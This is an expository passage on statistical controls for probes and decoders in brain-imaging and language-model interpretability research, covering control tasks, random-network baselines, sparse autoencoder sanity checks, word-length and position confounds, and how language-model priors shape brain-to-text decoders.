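Hewitt and Liang note that the best possible score on a control task is the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus whatever guessing achieves on the rest. If no test word occurred in training, the best possible score is chance. A probe can't predict the random tag for "piano" from those for "violin" and "drum", and the lookup table from the toy example has no entry for "piano".

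Brain-decoding studies that hold out whole words already prevent a decoder from scoring well by memorising a label for each word. Pereira and colleagues' decoder had enough voxels to fit any labels for its training words, but that wouldn't have helped it with the words left out. Running a control task on such a design would only confirm that the control score is at chance. Memorisation could help d'Ascoli and colleagues' decoder, because their test sentences contained many words from the training sentences. The equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's control for that decoder would be to replace each word's embedding with a fixed random one.

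*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that its probes of language models do not need a control task. The probes predict how often a given letter occurs in a word, and none of the test words were in the training set, which is a good reason to omit the control. The paper also argues that a single linear layer has the least possible capacity to memorise. This is a weaker reason, because Hewitt and Liang's linear probe, also a single layer, memorised most of its random tags.

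When test items are held out of training, selectivity, the real score minus the control score, can mislead. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) calculates it for probes that predict statistics of short word sequences, with no sequence in both the training and test sets. The paper scores probes by R², the share of the variance that a prediction explains, which is 0 for always predicting the average and negative for anything worse. The control probes had learned arbitrary values that were useless for new sequences, so their R² was below zero and selectivity was higher than the real score. For example, a real R² of 0.50 and a control R² of −0.10 would give a selectivity of 0.60. The real score on its own is easier to interpret in this setting.

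Holding out words isn't always practical for grammar, because English has only a few articles and a limited number of prepositions, and a probe that never saw "the" in training would be tested on an odd sample of the language. When words are held out, it is safer to hold out the whole word family. If "pianos" and "pianist" stay in the training set, a readout can do well on "piano" without having learned much that applies to other instruments.

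A readout tested on held-out words still learns from labels, for example that activity similar to that for "violin" indicates an instrument. But it can apply this to "piano" only if the brain or network itself responds similarly to the two words. The test doesn't show why the responses are similar, and the reason may be a confound such as word length.

Memorisation is easier to spot when it is ordinary overfitting, because the probe does badly on test data. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes MLP probes on Llama, Gemma and Mistral models that fitted their training data but had the right answer among their top ten on less than 10% of test items. The paper credits the control task with catching such cases, but the low test score is enough to reveal them.

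### Control tasks on larger models

Hewitt and Liang's figures come from one small 2018 model. Researchers have since used control tasks on transformers with billions of parameters, often adapting the tasks to structures other than words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to separate states it classes as "recovering" from those it classes as "failed", using activity from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B as the models wrote out their reasoning.

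A probe could exploit the state's position in the reasoning, because some positions may succeed more often than others. Suppose 20% of states succeed at an early position and 80% at a late one, with equally many states at each. A probe that uses only the position will rank a random success above a random failure 80% of the time, counting ties as half. It would score well on this measure without distinguishing any two states at the same position.

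The paper uses two controls. The first gives all states at a position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by recovering the position and memorising its label. This is Hewitt and Liang's control task with positions in place of words. The second shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves each position's success rate but randomises which questions succeed there. In the invented example, a probe that used only position would score 0.80 on both the real and the shuffled labels, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, would be zero. Against this second control, the real probes' mean selectivity was 0.284 on Llama and 0.263 on Qwen, and all 50 probes had positive selectivity.

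Position therefore doesn't explain their scores. Question difficulty still could, because attempts at easy questions may succeed at every position, and shuffling the labels also breaks their link with difficulty. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that linear probes can predict difficulty well, so this is a serious alternative. Shuffling labels only among questions of similar difficulty would test this explanation.

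Control scores can also help show when a model learns something. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* measures selectivity at checkpoints, saved copies of a model from different stages of its training. The control scores hardly changed, so nearly all the change in selectivity came from the real task. For two tasks about the length and depth of grammatical dependencies, selectivity was negative at every checkpoint because a linear probe could identify words more easily than syntax. But selectivity rose steadily throughout training, which is better evidence of learning than the sign of any single value.

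Some experiments have a built-in control because the activity at certain positions can't contain the claimed information. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) used probes to predict properties of five-word sentences, such as whether the object was animate, from the activity at each word. Llama models read from left to right, so their activity at words before the object can't depend on it. In a Llama model with 1.3 billion parameters, probes on those earlier words did badly. A good score there would have had to come from something else, such as verbs that usually take a living object. BERT, a 2018 transformer from Google, reads in both directions, and its probes did well at every word.

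### Noise in place of activity

Researchers can randomise the labels, or keep the real labels and replace the activity with random vectors. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) runs both controls on seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. What the noise control shows depends on how researchers assign the vectors.

If every occurrence gets a new random vector, the readout's input contains no information. The readout can still score 80% if 80% of the test items have the same label, so this control gives a more realistic baseline than assuming that all labels are equally common. Scoring above that baseline on random vectors points to an error in the analysis, such as a readout that also receives the item's position in the dataset. Noise input is also useful for testing decoders that generate text, because a language model can produce fluent sentences from noise.

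One control replaces the real activity for each word with a fixed random vector. The vector identifies the word but contains nothing about its meaning or grammar, so a readout can learn the real labels only by memorising them word by word. It might still do well on part-of-speech tagging, because a word like "piano" is nearly always a noun, but its score should fall to chance on words held out of training. This control estimates how well a readout could score by memorising the real labels, which selectivity does not measure. The estimate is rough, because words may be easier or harder to identify from random vectors than from real activity.

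### The dead salmon and its successors

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration that brain imaging can produce a result when there is no signal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts that they put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found voxels whose activity was significantly related to the task.

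The researchers had deliberately left out a correction for multiple comparisons. With 50,000 voxels and a threshold of p < 0.001, about 50 voxels will pass by chance, even in a dead animal. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable chance of any false positive by the number of tests. To keep that chance to 5% across 50,000 voxels, each voxel has to reach p < 0.000001.

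*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a 2026 position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, applies the idea to language models. Its "dead salmon" is an untrained copy of BERT with random weights. The paper runs 300 sentences from film reviews through this copy and averages its activity over the words of each sentence. Several components of this activity correlate with whether the review is positive or negative, at p < 0.05 without correction for multiple comparisons. A simple probe also predicts the sentiment of held-out sentences better than guessing.

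The two findings have different causes. The individual correlations resemble those in the salmon, and according to the paper, a correction for multiple comparisons should remove them. That correction won't remove a probe's success on a random network, which can be real and replicate with new data because the network's activity does contain information about sentiment.

### Why untrained networks give good scores

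A network with random weights still receives real text. Suppose each word w has a random vector e_w, and a sentence of n words contains it c_w times. Leaving aside the layers above, the averaged activity is

h = (1/n) Σ c_w e_w.

A linear probe with weights v then computes

v · h = (1/n) Σ c_w (v · e_w).

In effect, the probe gives each word a score, v · e_w, and averages the scores over the sentence. Training on labelled reviews can raise the score of "wonderful" and lower that of "awful". The network supplies only a record of which words occurred, and the probe learns from the labels how those words relate to sentiment. The probe correctly shows that sentiment can be decoded from the activity, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned about sentiment.

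Random layers preserve much of the information in the word vectors below them. They generally keep different inputs distinct, and random linear maps into many dimensions also roughly preserve the distances between inputs. Random layers that mix information between words can also give a probe context. If such a layer adds some of the vector for "the" to the vector for "record", a probe can learn that this combination usually indicates a noun, even though the network was never trained to use articles that way.

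In Hewitt and Liang's table, a linear probe reached 96.3% on part-of-speech tagging with an untrained network, almost as much as the 96.6% it reached with ELMo's second layer. But words were much easier to identify from the untrained network, where control accuracy was 75.7%, against 65.2% for ELMo's second layer. The two probes could therefore have reached similar scores in different ways, one mostly from word identity and the other partly from what ELMo had learned, so the near-tie doesn't show that the second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang report that Zhang and Bowman found a similar near-tie in 2018 and separated the two networks by training the probes on fewer examples, which hurt the untrained network more. Description length uses the same difference in how quickly a probe learns.

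An untrained network can be a demanding baseline, but comparing it with a trained network doesn't settle every claim about a probe. If the probe is clearly more accurate on the trained network, training has made the property easier to read out. The probe might still be relying on a correlated property, since training can make that easier to read out too. If the probe is equally accurate on both networks, training may still have changed what it relies on.

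### Testing against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the untrained baseline into a significance test. Researchers randomise the network's weights many times, train a probe on each random copy and use the scores to calculate a p-value with the formula for permutation tests. They keep the real labels, so the random copies preserve everything that a probe can get from the input.

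In the paper's first version, probes for sentiment beat guessing on every layer of the trained BERT but did not significantly beat probes on random copies on any layer, though their advantage grew in the later layers. That version used 20 random copies, so the lowest possible p-value was 1/21, or 0.048, and a single copy that matched the trained network would have raised it to 0.095. The result is therefore weak evidence that BERT's layers add nothing about sentiment, but much stronger evidence that beating a 50% baseline means little. For part-of-speech tagging, only the middle layers remained significantly better than the random copies.

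A third experiment used probes on Pythia-160m, a small transformer, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random copies kept the trained word embeddings and had random weights only in the layers above. Probes on these copies still had an R² of about 0.38 at the last layer, because place names that occur in similar contexts have similar embeddings, which therefore already contain some geographic information. The trained network did only slightly better than the random copies in the early layers, but the difference was clearly significant by the last layer. Randomising the embeddings as well would have tested what the whole network had learned, rather than what its layers add to the embeddings.

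The paper lists further alternatives, such as randomising a single block of layers, using partly trained checkpoints or applying a random rotation to the activity. A random rotation can't test a ridge probe because, as with rotated embeddings, the probe's weights compensate for it, so the score stays exactly the same and p is always 1. It is informative only for methods that depend on the original axes, such as those that interpret single neurons.

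The paper calls a test against random networks "a low bar". It proposes more broadly that researchers treat every explanation of a network as a statistical estimate. They would state which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error. For an ordinary probe, the question is which label goes with a given activity pattern, the allowed explanations are all linear classifiers, and the error is the rate of wrong labels. Researchers would then report the uncertainty of the result and check whether quite different explanations fit equally well. Stating the question would make it harder to pass off decodability as evidence that a network computes something, because the question would be only about decodability. No significance test can show from decodability alone that the network performs the computation.

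### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Random baselines have also raised doubts about sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding concepts in language models without labels. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary,

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m,

where most of the z values, called latents, are zero for any given x. Its encoder computes the latents and its decoder holds the directions. Researchers hope that each latent stands for a concept that the network itself uses, such as "expressions of kindness".

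In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and its activity but randomised part of the autoencoder. In the "frozen decoder" version, the decoder's directions stay at random values and only the encoder learns. In the "frozen encoder" version, random weights largely determine which texts activate each latent. The "soft-frozen decoder" version lets each direction move but keeps its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

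Most of the tests used Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2,304-dimensional activity, and dictionaries of 73,728 directions. To score interpretability, one copy of GPT-4o-mini described each latent from the texts that activated it most, and another used the description to guess which of 100 further texts would activate it. Chance is 0.5. For sparse probing, the researchers picked the single latent that differed most between two classes, for example positive and negative reviews, and trained a probe on it alone. They reported interpretability scores of 0.87 for the random baselines and 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, and sparse probing scores of 0.69 and 0.72. They also tested whether replacing latents could change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others.

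No single baseline achieved all of these near-matches. These are averages over three runs for one type of autoencoder on layer 12:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The interpretability result depends on the soft-frozen decoder. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. And the soft-frozen decoder is less random than it sounds. A direction that satisfies the limit can be

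d = 0.8d₀ + 0.6u,

where d₀ is the random starting point and u is any direction at right angles to it. The autoencoder can therefore learn a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to u, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have one of about 0.02. That leaves plenty of room to learn real features, so this baseline can't show that random directions are as interpretable as learned ones.

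The sparse-probing result is stronger because the frozen decoder's directions are random. This baseline scored 0.69 and the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.72, where chance is 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues explain that, with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept. The language model's activity contains the information whichever autoencoder is used, and the selection step finds a latent that happens to pick some of it up. A sparse-probing score of 0.72 is therefore poor evidence that training the autoencoder isolated the concept.

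Trained autoencoders still did significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on editing, across layers and models. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not the method itself. In their simulations with known features, three of four autoencoder types explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, so an autoencoder can score high on reconstruction while missing most of them.

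In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained ordinary sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. Korznikov and colleagues report that Heap's team still found features that looked interpretable. The autoencoders had learned their directions, but the transformers were untrained, so any pattern in the features must have come from the text.

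## Ruling out word length, frequency and other correlated properties

A decoder that relies on word length can pass a permutation test and do well on held-out words, because length correlates with meaning in English generally, not just in the training list. To rule out a confound, researchers have to identify it and design a test for it.

### How word length can produce a good score

Foster, Williams and colleagues describe a chain of correlations linking word embeddings to the visual size of words in *Using EEG to decode semantics during an artificial language learning task* (2021). Some embedding dimensions correlate with word frequency, frequent words tend to be short, and longer words take up more of the visual field. A decoder can therefore learn to associate the brain's response to wide words with the part of the embedding space that contains rare words. It would then beat chance on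 new words using information already available in the retina.

To see how large the effect could be, suppose a decoder can tell long words from short ones perfectly but knows nothing else, and that half the words are long. It returns the average embedding of the long training words or of the short ones. Suppose this is enough to match a long and a short word to their embeddings correctly 70% of the time. By the formula from Shirakawa and colleagues, pairwise accuracy is then

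0.5/2 + (1 − 1/2) × 0.7 = 0.60.

With 180 independent pairs, guessing would do this well only about once in 200 tries.

Foster and colleagues report that in an MEG study by Sudre and colleagues, which used words with drawings, the earliest decodable signals were related to visual features such as word length.

### Arbitrary symbols instead of words

In a study by Foster and colleagues, 25 students learned by trial and error that each of 60 symbols from the Tamil and Manipuri scripts stood for an English word. The researchers had paired words and symbols at random, so a word's length had no systematic effect on how its symbol looked. In each trial, a symbol appeared alone for half a second, followed by four English words to choose from. The researchers then used ridge regression to predict the correct word's embedding from the EEG.

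Pairwise accuracy was 69% when the analysis used only the half second before the English words appeared. The analysis excluded the first two trials of each symbol and averaged the rest over all participants. Some symbols that looked alike might by chance also have stood for similar words, but a permutation test can account for this because the pairing was random. Each shuffle of the words among the symbols is a pairing that the researchers could equally well have drawn. This does not justify shuffling the embeddings of ordinary printed words, because nobody assigned their lengths at random.

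The researchers also compared decoding accuracy at different stages of learning, since a symbol looks the same before and after someone learns it. Accuracy was significantly higher on trials 4–6 than on trials 1–3, but only when they included the first 200 milliseconds after the English words appeared, when the answer was on the screen. With the symbol alone, accuracy was not above chance for any set of three trials, perhaps because data from three trials are too noisy.

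The design doesn't remove every confound. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have recalled the sound of the English word without its meaning. If so, word length could still be a confound, because longer words take longer to say. Word frequency also remains a confound, since common words may be easier to recall. The first six symbols all stood for pronouns or verbs, so the order of learning could also be confounded with grammatical type.

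### Alternatives of equal length

Researchers who use ordinary text can't replace its words with symbols, but they can choose which words the decoder has to tell apart. *Single-Trial MEG Data Can Be Denoised Through Cross-Subject Predictive Modeling* (Ravishankar, Toneva and Wehbe, 2021) used recordings of eight people reading a 5,176-word chapter of *Harry Potter* one word at a time. The decoder predicted each word's context-free embedding from ELMo. A prediction counted as correct if the word's true embedding was closer to the vector decoded for that word than to the vector decoded for another word.

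In the control condition, the two words always had the same number of letters, such as "Harry" and "There". A decoder that used only length would return the same vector for both and score at chance. Accuracy fell but stayed significantly above chance, so length explained part of the original score but not all of it. Matching the words on length also controls for eye movements, to the extent that they depend on word length.

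This method works with an existing decoder and any property that researchers can measure, but it controls only for the properties they match. "Harry" and "There" still differ in frequency and part of speech. Each additional property researchers match leaves fewer suitable alternatives.

The size of the remaining effect is hard to judge from these scores. To detect weak signals, Ravishankar and colleagues summed the distances for up to 20 pairs before deciding whether the decoder was right. If a decoder gets 55% of single pairs right, grouping 20 independent pairs raises its accuracy to about 71%.

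They also denoised each person's data by predicting it from other people's recordings, which improved decoding. Denoising can't separate meaning from length, because everyone read the same words. The stronger signal for longer words was easier to see after denoising.

### Measuring a confound and removing it

In *A Neurosemantic Theory of Concrete Noun Representation*, Just, Cherkassky and colleagues (2010) found a word-length signal without looking for one. Eleven people in an fMRI scanner read 60 nouns, without pictures, and thought about the properties of each object. The researchers used factor analysis to find a few response patterns that many voxels shared. Three of the factors were related to meaning: manipulating objects, eating and shelter. The fourth correlated at 0.90 with word length, and many of its voxels were in the primary visual cortex.

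They then tried to identify which of the 60 words a person was reading, using voxels chosen for different factors:

| Factors used to choose voxels | Number of voxels | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 80 | 0.724 |
| The three related to meaning | 60 | 0.676 |
| Word length | 20 | 0.663 |
| Shelter | 25 | 0.655 |
| Manipulation | 20 | 0.632 |
| Eating | 15 | 0.593 |

The classifier was almost as accurate with 20 voxels chosen for word length as with 60 chosen for meaning. Leaving out the length voxels lowered accuracy by 0.048, to 0.676, though part of that drop may come from having fewer voxels. The remaining accuracy may still partly depend on length, because a voxel that matches the "eating" factor can also respond to length. The classifier was also trained on other recordings of the same 60 words, so any stable difference between the words' patterns could have raised its accuracy.

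A more direct method is to estimate how much activity changes with word length and subtract that effect. This has to be done separately within each round of cross-validation. Suppose all the instruments on a list have long names and all the other words are short, and a classifier uses one voxel:

| | Instruments (long) | Other words (short) |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | 7, 4, 4 | 3, 3, 0 |
| After subtracting the effect of length | 2, −1, −1 | 1, 1, −2 |

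The classifier leaves out one word at a time and assigns it to the group with the nearer average. It gets all six words right with the original values, but all six wrong if researchers estimate the length effect from all six words and subtract it. After the subtraction, each group's values add up to zero, so leaving out a positive value makes the average of the rest of its group negative. For example, when the classifier leaves out the instrument with the value 2, the other two instruments average −1 and the short words average 0. The left-out word is closer to 0, so the classifier labels it "not an instrument".

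If researchers instead estimate the effect from the five training words alone, both groups of training words average zero after the subtraction. The classifier can then only guess, which is the right result when length and category coincide. When they coincide only partly, subtracting an effect estimated from the whole dataset can still lower the score and hide real information. The rule of using only the training data applies to any step that learns from the data. Just and colleagues followed it when they predicted activity for new words, running a new factor analysis for each of the 1,770 pairs of held-out words. Their model matched 80% of pairs correctly, but word length was one of its four predictors, so the score doesn't measure meaning alone.

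Researchers can also leave the confound in the data and measure how much another property improves on predictions made from the confound alone. Ravishankar and colleagues did this for surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is given the words before it. Surprisal correlates strongly with length and frequency, so they fitted one encoding model with length and frequency and another that added surprisal. Surprisal improved the predictions most about 300–400 milliseconds after the word appeared.

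### The same form with different meanings

Another approach is to keep a word's sound constant and change its meaning. In *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* (2024), Jamali, Grannan and colleagues recorded single neurons in the left prefrontal cortex of 13 people who were awake during brain surgery. The participants listened to sentences that included homophones, such as "sun" and "son". Across 115 neurons, activity differed more between homophones than between words that sound different but belong to the same category, such as "son" and "dad". Neurons that responded only to sound would have shown the opposite pattern.

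However, the homophones occurred in different sentences. A sentence about a son is more likely to resemble one about a dad than one about the sun, so neurons that tracked the topic of the sentence could produce the same result. Two other findings suggest that context mattered. When participants heard the same words in random order, an index of how selectively neurons responded to one category fell from 0.34 to 0.19. And when Jamali and colleagues decoded which of nine categories a word belonged to, accuracy was 26% for the most predictable words but only 10% for the least predictable (chance is 11%). These findings fit both their view that the neurons represent meaning in context and a simpler account, in which much of the decodable information comes from the preceding words.

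The same problem can arise with written homonyms. Hoffman and Tamm (2020), in *Barking up the right tree*, report that fMRI patterns in the ventral anterior temporal lobe distinguish "bark" after "tree" from "bark" after "dog". "Bark" has the same length and spelling in both cases, but the word before it differs, and fMRI is too slow to easily separate the responses to neighbouring words.

Jamali and colleagues also played nonwords such as "blicket", which sound like English but mean nothing. Of 48 neurons, 27 responded differently to words and nonwords, far more than the two or three expected by chance. But nonwords are unfamiliar as well as meaningless, so a neuron that tracked only familiarity would also respond differently to them.

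They trained a decoder on sentences and tested it on short stories in a different style. Using only nine neurons from three people, it chose the right category for 28% of words. The decoder therefore probably didn't rely on quirks of the original sentences, although 28 of the 70 distinct words in the stories had also appeared in those sentences.

### Neighbouring sentences in training and test data

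Some confounds come from the recording rather than the words. fMRI signals change slowly, so recordings made a few seconds apart resemble each other whatever the person is reading. If researchers assign sentences to training and test sets at random, most test sentences will have a neighbour from the same passage in the training set.

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, examined this in encoding models for the sentence recordings from Pereira and colleagues. Several earlier studies had used random splits of these data to compare language models with the brain. Feghhi and colleagues built a rival model that contained no information about the words. Each sentence had a feature of its own, which they blurred over the neighbouring sentences in the passage. The four sentences of a passage might then have the features

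(1, 0.6, 0.1, 0), (0.6, 1, 0.6, 0.1), (0.1, 0.6, 1, 0.6), (0, 0.1, 0.6, 1),

with zeros for every other passage. These features encode only which sentences were close together in time.

With random splits, this model predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2. It accounted for 82% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the set of 384 sentences and 63% in the set of 243. Slow drift in the signal may not explain all of this, because sentences from one passage also share a topic, and similar content could produce similar activity. Either way, a model could score well on this test without representing anything about language.

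When Feghhi and colleagues held out whole passages instead of splitting the data at random, the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers nearly reversed. The early and late layers scored better with random splits, and the middle layers scored better with held-out passages. Across layers, scores from the two methods correlated at −0.93 in one set of sentences and −0.76 in the other. The choice of split can therefore change which part of a language model looks most like the brain. For continuous recordings, Ravishankar and colleagues also discarded 30 seconds of data at each end of every test block, so that no test word was right next to a training word.

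Pereira and colleagues' own decoder avoided this problem because they trained it on single words recorded in other sessions.

### Sentence length and position

Holding out passages doesn't remove properties that recur in every passage. Feghhi and colleagues found that two such properties, the number of words in a sentence and the sentence's position in the passage, together predicted brain activity better than any model that included an untrained GPT2-XL. After correction for multiple comparisons, adding the untrained network did not significantly improve the prediction for any voxel. This offers a simpler explanation for earlier findings that untrained language models predict brain activity surprisingly well, which some researchers had taken as a sign that the transformer architecture itself is brain-like.

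An untrained network encodes a sentence's position and length by accident. GPT-2 adds a vector for each token's position to the input, so sentences at the same position in their passages get similar activity even when those vectors are random. The network's nonlinear function also turns inputs that average zero into outputs with a positive average. Feghhi and colleagues summed the activity over all tokens in a sentence, so the average total grew with sentence length. If the average output is 0.2 per token, for instance, the average total is 2 for a 10-token sentence and 4 for a 20-token one.

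Position can also distort comparisons between trained models. Feghhi and colleagues cite evidence that the fMRI signal ramps up at the start of a story. A transformer with position vectors could predict this ramp, while GloVe could not, so the transformer would seem to be a better model of language in the brain. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) compares brain scores with and without positional information and concludes that position is key to the scores. But for models trained to fill in missing words, the best scores without positional information were close to those with it, possibly because such models can infer position from the text. Removing the position vectors may therefore not remove the confound.

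### Surface baselines for language models

A probe of a language model can rely on surface properties too. If "instrument" sentences mostly come from concert reviews and the others from hardware catalogues, style alone may separate them. A common check is to train a second classifier on surface features, such as which words occur and how long the text is. If this classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the network computed anything beyond those features.

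Matched pairs provide a stricter test. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so a classifier that uses only which words occur must give both the same answer. If the task is to classify whether the dog did the biting, the classifier will get exactly one right. Both sentences must be on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise, a classifier that memorised the training sentence would give its partner the same label and score below chance.

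*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) shows how hard it can be to correct for surface differences when the texts aren't matched. Its probes were meant to detect whether a language model had seen a text during training, but the confounds work the same way in probes for meaning. One popular dataset compares Wikipedia texts from before and after a model's training period, which also differ in topic and vocabulary. A classifier that used only surface features, and nothing the model had computed, separated the two groups with 86% accuracy. On two other collections, where both groups came from the same source, it performed at chance.

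A probe's lead over the surface classifier is meaningful only if the classifier is about as well trained as the probe. Braun tested subtracting the surface classifier's accuracy from the probe's, using simulated activity that contained no sign of whether the model had seen a text. The method gave a false positive in 3% of runs with 96 surface features and in 99% with 1,200. The additional features made the surface classifier harder to train, so its accuracy fell from 65% to 57% and the probe looked better by comparison.

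Braun's alternative is to compare the probe's accuracy across layers. Write A_ℓ for accuracy at layer ℓ and S for the surface classifier's accuracy, and choose layer weights w_ℓ that add up to zero. Then

Σ w_ℓ(A_ℓ − S) = Σ w_ℓA_ℓ,

so the surface classifier no longer affects the result. But surface differences can themselves be easier to decode at some layers than at others. To estimate this, Braun divided texts that the model had not seen into two groups with a similar surface difference, trained probes to separate them, and subtracted the resulting pattern across layers.

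The final experiment used a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Other researchers had inserted a random half of a question set into its training data, so the two halves differed only by chance. One of four tests gave p = 0.0075, but it was for questions inserted 7 times rather than 50, and more copies should leave a stronger trace. The correction varied a lot depending on how Braun divided the unseen texts. Accounting for that variation raised p to 0.0745, and Braun reports no evidence that the probe had detected which questions the model had seen. This is a small study on one question set, but any correction for a confound is an estimate, and the significance test should account for its error.

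### New topics and formats

Researchers can also test a probe on other topics or formats, as with the probes for malicious prompts that did much worse on datasets they weren't trained on. Such a test reveals a confound only if the confound's relation to the target property differs between the training and test data. For example, if instruments have longer names than other things in both concert reviews and encyclopedias, a probe that uses word length will do well on both.

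A more informative test reverses the relation between word length and category. Suppose a rule based on length correctly classifies 80% of the training words as instruments or other words. Researchers could then choose test words for which the same rule is right only 20% of the time, including short instruments such as "lute" and long tools such as "screwdriver". A probe that relied on length would score about 20%, while one that had learned something about instruments should stay above 50%. A score in between would suggest that the probe used both.

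### When a control removes meaning as well

Controlling for everything that correlates with meaning can also remove information about meaning. For example, people often talk about food and family because these matter to them. If researchers remove all activity related to word frequency, they may also remove some that reflects how important or familiar the thing itself is.

Researchers can separate unique from shared variance, as they do for overlapping embedding spaces, but they still can't tell from the data how much of the shared variance is due to meaning and how much to length or frequency. If they report only the variance unique to meaning, they assume that all of the shared variance is due to the confounds.

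What counts as a confound also depends on the claim. Feghhi and colleagues held out whole passages and could explain most of the trained GPT2-XL's brain score with sentence length, sentence position and static word embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every context. This is a good argument against the claim that the score mostly reflects how GPT2-XL combines words into sentences. It doesn't show that the score is unrelated to meaning, because static embeddings contain a lot of information about word meaning. Similarly, a probe that fails to beat a bag-of-words classifier may still be using the meanings of individual words.

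The arbitrary symbols avoid this trade-off for visual length. Foster and colleagues assigned the symbols at random, so a word's meaning had no systematic relation to what was on the screen, and they didn't have to subtract anything from the EEG. Researchers can't randomly assign frequency to words that people already know, but they could teach people invented names for things and vary how often each name occurs.

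## When the decoder is itself a language model

When a decoder returns single words, its mistakes are easy to see. The decoder built by d'Ascoli and colleagues uses no text generator, and the strings of words it predicts often have no clear meaning. Many other recent decoders use a language model to write whole sentences, which are fluent even if the activity contains nothing to base them on.

### How a language model fills the gaps

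Researchers combine activity with a language model in two main ways. They can convert the activity into vectors and give these to the language model as input, in place of word embeddings. Or they can let the language model propose texts and score each one by how well it fits the activity. The second method follows Bayes' rule,

P(text | activity) ∝ P(activity | text) × P(text).

The last factor is the prior, the probability that the language model gives to the text before it receives any activity. Suppose a person hears "He picked up the accordion" and the decoder has already got the first four words right. These invented numbers show how it might choose the fifth:

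| Word | Prior probability | Relative fit to the activity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| phone | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
| guitar | 0.02 | 40 | 0.80 |
| accordion | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.01 |

The activity fits "accordion" best, but the decoder outputs "guitar" because people pick up guitars far more often. The information that the object is an instrument comes from the activity, while the language model determines which instrument. If the activity contained no information, "accordion", "guitar" and "phone" would fit it equally well, and the decoder would output "phone".

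The error then affects later words. After "guitar", the language model may continue with "and began to play". If the story continues the same way, four more words count as correctly decoded, even though the activity for those words may have contributed nothing to the output.

A language model with the first kind of input can fail in the same way. If the vectors are uninformative, it learns to ignore them and writes sentences typical of its training data.

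This isn't a problem if the aim is to help someone communicate. *Generalizable spelling using a speech neuroprosthesis* reports separate results for each stage of a system that let a person with severe paralysis use a speech implant to spell out sentences by silently trying to say a code word for each letter. The classifier for neural activity got a median of 35% of characters wrong, significantly better than chance, but its median word error rate was 100%, partly because this stage inserted no spaces. Restricting the output to a fixed vocabulary significantly lowered both error rates, even before the researchers added a language model. The classifier's 35% character error rate is the best guide to what the neural activity contained.

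### Stories from fMRI

In *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023) used the scoring method with three people who listened to stories in a scanner. A language model proposed continuations, an encoding model predicted the brain activity for each, and the decoder kept the continuations whose predicted activity best matched the recording. As a baseline, the researchers had the language model generate text without using the brain recordings to choose the words. The decoded text was significantly closer to the story than the baseline text was.

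The decoded text often kept the gist but changed the words. When the storyteller said "i was crying i had no wallet", one participant's decoder produced "i was crying i didn't have my purse". At other times the text was fluent but wrong. When the storyteller talked about sharing a cigarette with a stranger, another decoder produced text about a husband's two weeks in hospital.

About four minutes into the story, the storyteller says that she and the stranger both went to college. In the first six minutes, the words "college" and "university" appear in all three decoded texts, but only within half a minute of this remark. The language model couldn't have predicted when the subject would come up, so the timing probably came from the recordings, although one topic in one story is weak evidence. All three texts also mention engineering in the same half minute, but the storyteller doesn't. This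 detail likely came from the language model, since engineering is plausible in a conversation about college and jobs.

Another control kept the story the same and changed what the participants attended to. Doctrow reports in *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words*, a summary from the US National Institutes of Health, that the decoder could not reproduce the story when participants named and imagined animals or told themselves a different story. The sound and the language model were the same, so neither can explain the decoder's success by itself. But attention can also strengthen the brain's response to sound, so the result doesn't show that the decoder used only meaning. Doctrow also reports that a decoder worked only for the person it was trained on, which is further evidence that the language model wasn't producing the stories on its own.

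### Correct previous words and noise input

Language models normally write one token at a time and use their own earlier output to choose the next. During training, researchers often give them the correct previous tokens instead, a technique called teacher forcing. This speeds up learning, but it inflates scores if it is also used in testing.

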